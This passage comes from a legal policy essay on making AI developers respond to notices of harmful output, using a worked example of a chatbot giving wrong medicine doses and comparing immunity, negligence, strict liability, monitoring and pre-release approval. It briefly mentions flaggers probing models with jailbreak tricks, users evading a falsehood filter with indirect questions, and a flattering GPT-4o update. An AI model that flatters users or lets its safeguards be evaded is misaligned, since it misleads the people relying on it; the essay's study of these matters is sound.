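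Security researchers disagree about whether deadlines should depend on severity. Anthropic's deadlines do. Silvanovich argues that they shouldn't, because severity affects how much damage an attacker can do with a flaw but not how likely the attacker is to find it. This is a fair point about jailbreaks, but it doesn't apply to Nestling's wrong dose, which reaches parents whether or not anybody is looking for it. For faults like that, the harm per day is the number of bad answers per day multiplied by the damage each does, so severity should affect the deadline.

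A schedule for AI faults might look like this:

| Severity | Example | Acknowledge | Assess | Temporary mitigation | Lasting correction or progress report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Usable instructions for a nerve agent | 1 day | 1 day | 2 days | 30 days |
| High | Wrong doses of medicine | 1 day | 3 working days | 7 days | 45 days |
| Moderate | Advice that could ruin a washing machine | 1 day | 10 working days | 30 days | 90 days |

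The first two deadlines would start when the notice arrives, and the last two when the developer counts as knowing that the fault is real. Most of the longer periods come from rules for consumer products and software, and nobody has tested them on AI faults, so a legislature should expect to revise them.

To stop developers from underrating faults to gain time, the law could define the levels by their possible consequences, require written reasons for choosing a lower level than the sender proposed, and let a regulator overrule the choice. If the developer does not acknowledge the notice, the sender should be able to take it to the regulator. Anthropic plans a similar step for software flaws, turning to an outside coordinator if it gets no reply within 15 days.

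The last column allows a progress report because no developer can promise that retraining will work by a certain date. Project Zero has had a related problem with software vendors, whom it often had to contact several times to agree on whether they had fixed a flaw. Under its new policy, it will normally publish at the deadline either way. An AI developer could likewise have to disclose the measured failure rate on the due date, whether or not it considers the fault fixed. For critical faults, it should send the details only to the regulator.

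Some corrections will need longer. For example, Anthropic agrees on a separate timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure. But extensions can be rare. Project Zero lists only 10 among 2,103 cases, including one of 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a set of processor flaws.

### From the notice to the correction

The parent's notice about Nestling reaches both the app company and the developer of Corvid 3 on the evening of Tuesday, November 3. Suppose parents ask the app 2,000 times a day to convert 5 milliliters. At a failure rate of 4.5%, the app gives 90 wrong answers a day.

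On Wednesday, the developer sends the parent a numbered receipt. The developer rates the fault as high, so it has until Friday to assess the fault. Its engineers ask the question 400 times and get "one tablespoon" 18 times. They also try other amounts and find the same mistake at 10 milliliters, which the parent had not tested.

That Friday, November 6, the developer tells Nestling and every other company that uses Corvid 3. Nestling puts a warning in the app and searches its logs for parents who received the wrong answer, so it can message them directly.

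The deadline for temporary mitigation is November 13. On the evening of November 9, Nestling adds a filter that replaces any conversion from milliliters to spoons with advice to use the syringe that came with the medicine. The filter catches 95% of the wrong answers. It also blocks correct conversions, including those for parents following a recipe, but that is acceptable for a few weeks.

By then, about 540 parents have received the wrong answer since the notice. The filter reduces the rate to four or five a day, which adds 189 over the 42 days until the final deadline on December 21. The total is 729, compared with 4,320 if the developer had spent the whole period retraining the model and Nestling had added no filter.

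Before December 21, the developer retrains the model and tests it on 3,000 dosage questions that vary in amount and wording and were not in the training data. If it finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such questions is below about 1 in 1,000, and Nestling can remove the filter. If it finds five mistakes, Nestling should keep the filter, and the developer should report the result to the parent and the regulator with a date for the next attempt.

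## Would a different rule work better?

In the Nestling example, the developer's deadlines start only after the parent's notice, so the duty doesn't cover the wrong answers parents received before November 3. To cover those answers, a legislature could make the developer pay for every injury, require it to search for faults, or keep the model off the market until an official approves it. It could also protect the developer from most lawsuits, on the view that even a useful chatbot will sometimes be wrong.

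Two proposals from 2023 come closest to a duty to act on notice.

### Blocking a false statement

In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh argues from American defamation law that an AI company is very unlikely to know in advance that its model will invent a crime for a particular person, but that someone at the company does know once that person writes in with evidence. In his example, a chatbot invented a federal prosecution of a man he calls R.R. and supported it with quotes. R.R. could point out that the quotes don't appear in the publications the chatbot named. If the company then let its model keep making the claim, it would be repeating something it knew was probably false, which can amount to actual malice.

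*Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a draft of Volokh's argument on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, describes the remedy as a filter. The company would keep a table of known falsehoods and check the model's answers against it, without retraining the model. Volokh concedes that the filter would block some harmless mentions of R.R. and miss some rewordings of the story. He would require only reasonable steps, but the company would have to prove that it could not take even those. He worries little about users who get around the filter, because someone who has to trick a chatbot into repeating a story will probably know not to believe it.

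The company would not have to settle genuine disputes. If the model accurately reports an accusation from a credible source and the accused person denies it, Volokh is inclined to let the company leave the answer unchanged.

The Delaware judge in Starbuck's case against Google has since accepted, at an early stage, that ignored warnings can be evidence of actual malice. The filter looks less reliable than Volokh hoped. Starbuck says indirect questions got around Meta's version. He also says Google's AI made 22 statements about him, and a list of past fabrications would not block new ones.

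John Goldberg, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, raises a different problem. A person who hears from a friend that a chatbot is calling them a criminal may never find out who else saw the answer, and will struggle to prove any loss. Goldberg therefore thinks it is more reasonable to fear too little liability than too much. If he is right, developers could often ignore notices safely, because only the threat of a lawsuit enforces Volokh's duty. A regulator could fine a developer without finding the people who read the answer.

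### Extending the European system

The same year, the legal scholars Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer proposed extending the Digital Services Act's notice rules to large generative models. They thought the Act was already out of date when the EU passed it, because it does not cover a model's output until somebody posts it on a social network. By then, they argued, the harm is hard to stop, and the output may also be spreading through private groups that most of the Act's tools do not reach.

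Under the proposal, any user could report harmful output. Trusted flaggers, registered with an authority, might be campaign groups or volunteer programmers. They would also attack the model by trying prompts and looking for published tricks that defeat its safeguards, then submit the prompt and the output. Engineers at the developer or deployer would have to prioritize these notices, stop the prompt from working, and look for easy workarounds that other people would try next.

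This rule is closer than Volokh's filter to what a dangerous model needs, because the engineers have to look beyond the reported example. But it is still mostly a duty to stop prompts from working, and Anthropic's experiments with fictional dilemmas showed that good results on familiar cases can be a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. Somebody also has to pay the flaggers, and a study of those already working under the Digital Services Act takes its title from a quotation, *There is literally zero funding* (2026).

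Flaggers also need to know how much proof to send. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a paper on sites that host downloadable models, found no clear standard of evidence for acting on a complaint. It suggests "evidence packs" that set out what a flagger should provide.

*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (Zhang, 2024) makes the most direct case against both proposals. Copyright's notice system depends on three conditions: infringement happens in public, the evidence is fairly objective, and removal is affordable. Zhang argues that chatbots meet none of them.

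Zhang argues that because a chatbot conversation is private, a false answer does no substantial social harm unless the user spreads it. That is hard to accept in the Nestling case, where a parent measures out the medicine at home. Zhang is more persuasive about evidence. People disagree about what makes an answer harmful or biased, and vague complaints could overwhelm companies. This is a serious problem for the proposal by Hacker, Engel and Mauer, which would cover output that is "otherwise problematic" as well as illegal content. It is a much smaller problem for complaints about a wrong dose or an invented quote, which anyone can check.

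Zhang expects engineers to spend a lot of time retraining models and still leave many users dissatisfied. Volokh's filter avoids most of that work when the complaint is about a single statement. But Zhang is right that a notice about a general tendency can start expensive work with an uncertain result.

Zhang would keep notice systems voluntary because competition already pushes companies to improve their answers. But the users who tried the flattering update to GPT-4o liked it, so competition was pushing OpenAI toward worse answers. Competition also does little for victims who are not customers, such as the Philadelphia police.

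### One fault under six rules

Suppose a model starts giving 1,000 harmful answers a day. A user reports the fault on day 10, and the developer fixes it on day 14.

| Rule | Harmful answers in total | Answers for which the developer is answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | 14,000 | None |
| Duty to act on notice | 14,000 | 4,000 |
| Negligence, or a general duty of care | 14,000 | Anything from none to 14,000, depending on what a careful developer would have done |
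| Strict liability | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Compulsory monitoring that catches the fault on day 2 | 6,000 | Depends on which liability rule applies as well |
| Government approval before release | None if the examiners find the fault, otherwise 14,000 | Depends on which liability rule applies as well |

The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, defends **immunity** with conditions. Its *AI, Free Speech and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* proposes that a developer lose Section 230 protection only if its model invented a factual claim, the user had not prompted the invention, and the victim had sent a notice with the exact prompt and output. The version in the institute's journal (James Madison Institute, 2025) adds that the victim must show actual harm and that the developer must have failed to respond within a reasonable time. The proposal is in effect a notice rule with requirements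 that are hard to meet. For example, a detective who has only the text of a false tip could not supply the prompt.

Perhaps the strongest argument for immunity, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, is that an AI answer is a valuable first attempt at research, which the user can then check. Volokh rejects the legal privilege that would follow from this argument, because people often don't treat the answers as provisional. Immunity through section 230 would also give developers a reason to do less about safety. The more a developer shapes its model's answers, the weaker its claim that the words came from somebody else, as Peter Henderson explains in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023).

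**Negligence** makes a developer liable for harm it carelessly caused. Zhang, who opposes a compulsory notice duty, would let courts use the Hand formula to decide what is careless. Under this formula, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. If each harmful answer does $5 of damage on average, catching the fault on day 2 instead of day 10 prevents 8,000 harmful answers, or $40,000 of damage. If the monitoring needed to do this would have cost $30,000, a developer that went without it was careless and is liable for at least those 8,000 answers. If it would have cost $60,000, going without it was reasonable.

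Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence because it is flexible enough for models that people use for almost anything and takes account of their benefits to society. The weakness of negligence is that the victim has to prove what a careful developer would have done. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety or did something closely resembling a crime. A model that sent the police a false witness report might well meet this test.

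**Strict liability** makes the developer pay for the harm however careful it was. Ramakrishnan names two of its defenders: Renee Henson, who supports it for catastrophic harm, and Gabriel Weil, who would combine it with punitive damages. Its main advantage is that the developer gains by preventing harm even if nobody can prove what it knew. At $5 an answer, monitoring reduces what the developer owes from $70,000 to $30,000. That saves $40,000, so the developer will buy the $30,000 system without a court having to decide whether it should.

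Under a notice duty that also covers the developer's own discoveries, the same monitoring system saves no money, because the developer is liable for four days of harmful answers whether they start on day 2 or day 10. If only outside notices counted, monitoring would save the developer $20,000, because the developer would fix the fault before anybody complained. But a developer that found a fault could then leave it unfixed without liability until somebody complained.

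Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer pays for the harm its model does but doesn't collect all of the benefit. A company might therefore withdraw a medical chatbot that helps far more people than it hurts. Ramakrishnan also thinks any liability after the fact can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and so calls for regulation in advance as well.

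**A general duty of care** would require precautions against foreseeable harm before anyone complains. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026), Allie Maloney defends such a duty for chatbots that children use. Companies would have to test their products for risks to minors and publish the results. Maloney's best example is Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October while facing claims over several teenagers' suicides. A notice sent after a child's death is too late to help that child, and a bankrupt company may pay little of any court award, though Character.AI's technology will probably survive under license. Tech Policy Press' *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* calls for a similar duty in the EU.

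"Foreseeable" is a vague word, though, and a developer may not learn what it means until a judge applies it after a disaster. Required tests would make the duty more definite, but only for the dangers they cover.

Of the rules in the table, only **compulsory monitoring** reduces the number of harmful answers without relying on the developer to respond to a financial incentive or on an examiner to spot the fault. Ramakrishnan's regulation in advance would be a step toward this, because officials or neutral experts would ensure that developers properly investigate their models' risks.

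**Government approval before release**, which Senator Schiff's bill would introduce, is the only one of these rules that could prevent the first harmful answer. But examiners can test only for dangers they think of. Hacker, Engel and Mauer similarly argued, about an early draft of the EU's AI Act, that a developer cannot analyze every risk in every possible use of a general-purpose model. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, and government examiners might not have had one either. They would also have to repeat their work for every update.

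The example favors monitoring because it assumes that the system catches the fault in two days and costs nothing. If the model has a million conversations a day and the detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of them, staff will get about 1,000 false alarms a day on top of the 1,000 real cases. A detector not designed for this kind of fault might never find it. An alert user might report it on day 1, and a four-day fix would then limit the total to 5,000, fewer than with monitoring. The example also leaves out the useful answers that a hurried correction blocks. If the law allowed a week for a correction, a developer that took four days might not be answerable even for the 4,000.

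### Could complainants silence a model?

A politician convicted of fraud could write to every AI developer and deny the conviction. The easiest response would be to block the politician's name, and voters who asked about the conviction might never learn why they got no answer. Platforms have the same incentive to remove too much, but there the author can at least object.

In the United States, this is also a constitutional problem. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) argues that the First Amendment probably protects AI output, with established exceptions such as defamation. Part of the reason is that readers have a right to receive information. Henderson cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office hold back "communist political propaganda" from people who had asked for it.

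The best reply is to require developers to assess complaints, but not to block anything merely because someone complained. If a politician asked a developer to block true statements about their criminal conviction, the developer could confirm the conviction, refuse with reasons, and have no further duty. Volokh's exception for genuine disputes would protect the developer when the facts are unclear. Researchers should also be able to inspect what developers have blocked and at whose request, though publishing the whole list would spread the false accusations again.

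These safeguards work for verifiable facts. They would not help much with complaints that an answer is offensive or politically slanted, so a notice duty should leave those out. It is less clear how American courts would treat an order to correct bad medical advice. A developer could argue that stating a wrong dose is speech, while a regulator would call it a product defect.

### Who reads the conversations?

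People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their worst thoughts. A law that made developers search for dangerous answers would make them search those conversations too.

Developers can reduce the intrusion by testing their models with invented questions, but they will then find only the faults they thought to test for. They can also have software score real conversations and show staff only the ones it flags. This gives users limited protection, since the cases of Jane Doe's alleged stalker and the Tumbler Ridge attacker show that employees do read flagged conversations and may consider calling the police. A monitoring law could let developers use what they find to correct the model, but strictly limit when they may use it against the user.

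The EU has chosen outside scrutiny instead of a general duty to monitor. From January 2027, OpenAI must submit ChatGPT's search function to independent audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that vetted researchers will also be able to request data to study the function's systemic risks and judge whether OpenAI's remedies are adequate. This scrutiny could reveal a widespread fault, but probably not within two days.

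Notices intrude much less on privacy, because the parent who reports Nestling chooses which conversations to hand over. The exception is a complaint about somebody else's conversations, such as Doe's, which OpenAI could have checked only by reading that person's private conversations.

### When a notice duty replaces another rule

A notice duty can work alongside most of these rules. Monitoring finds the faults that a developer has built detectors for, and notices can reveal others. Approval happens before release, so notices can add information from actual use. Under strict liability, a notice lets the developer stop the harm before it owes more compensation. In a negligence case, an ignored notice is strong evidence of carelessness.

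A notice-and-action duty displaces a rival rule when the law treats a prompt response as a defense. In Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo propose that AI companies accept the Digital Services Act's duties on notices and risks in return for the lighter liability that hosts enjoy. They point out that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply before anyone builds a model into a product, and so miss safeguards in the product itself, such as a warning or an automatic end to a conversation about self-harm. They also think the exchange would particularly help smaller companies. When the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* pointed out that the label "platform" would have given OpenAI a safe harbor.

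In the example, the exchange would excuse the developer for the first 10,000 harmful answers, so the developer would have no legal reason to look for the fault before day 10. A developer also has a much weaker claim to this protection than a host does, because it trained the model itself.

Volokh's version protects developers less. If the company promptly blocked the falsehood, R.R. could not win a claim that it knowingly published it, but could still sue for negligence if, for instance, the company had unreasonably left out a workable way for the model to check itself. A statute could make a similar distinction for other harms. A developer that met its deadline would avoid fines and punitive damages for the period before the notice, but would still have to compensate people it had injured. The statute should state this duty to compensate explicitly, because otherwise a developer that has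 answered every notice on time will argue that it has done everything the law required.
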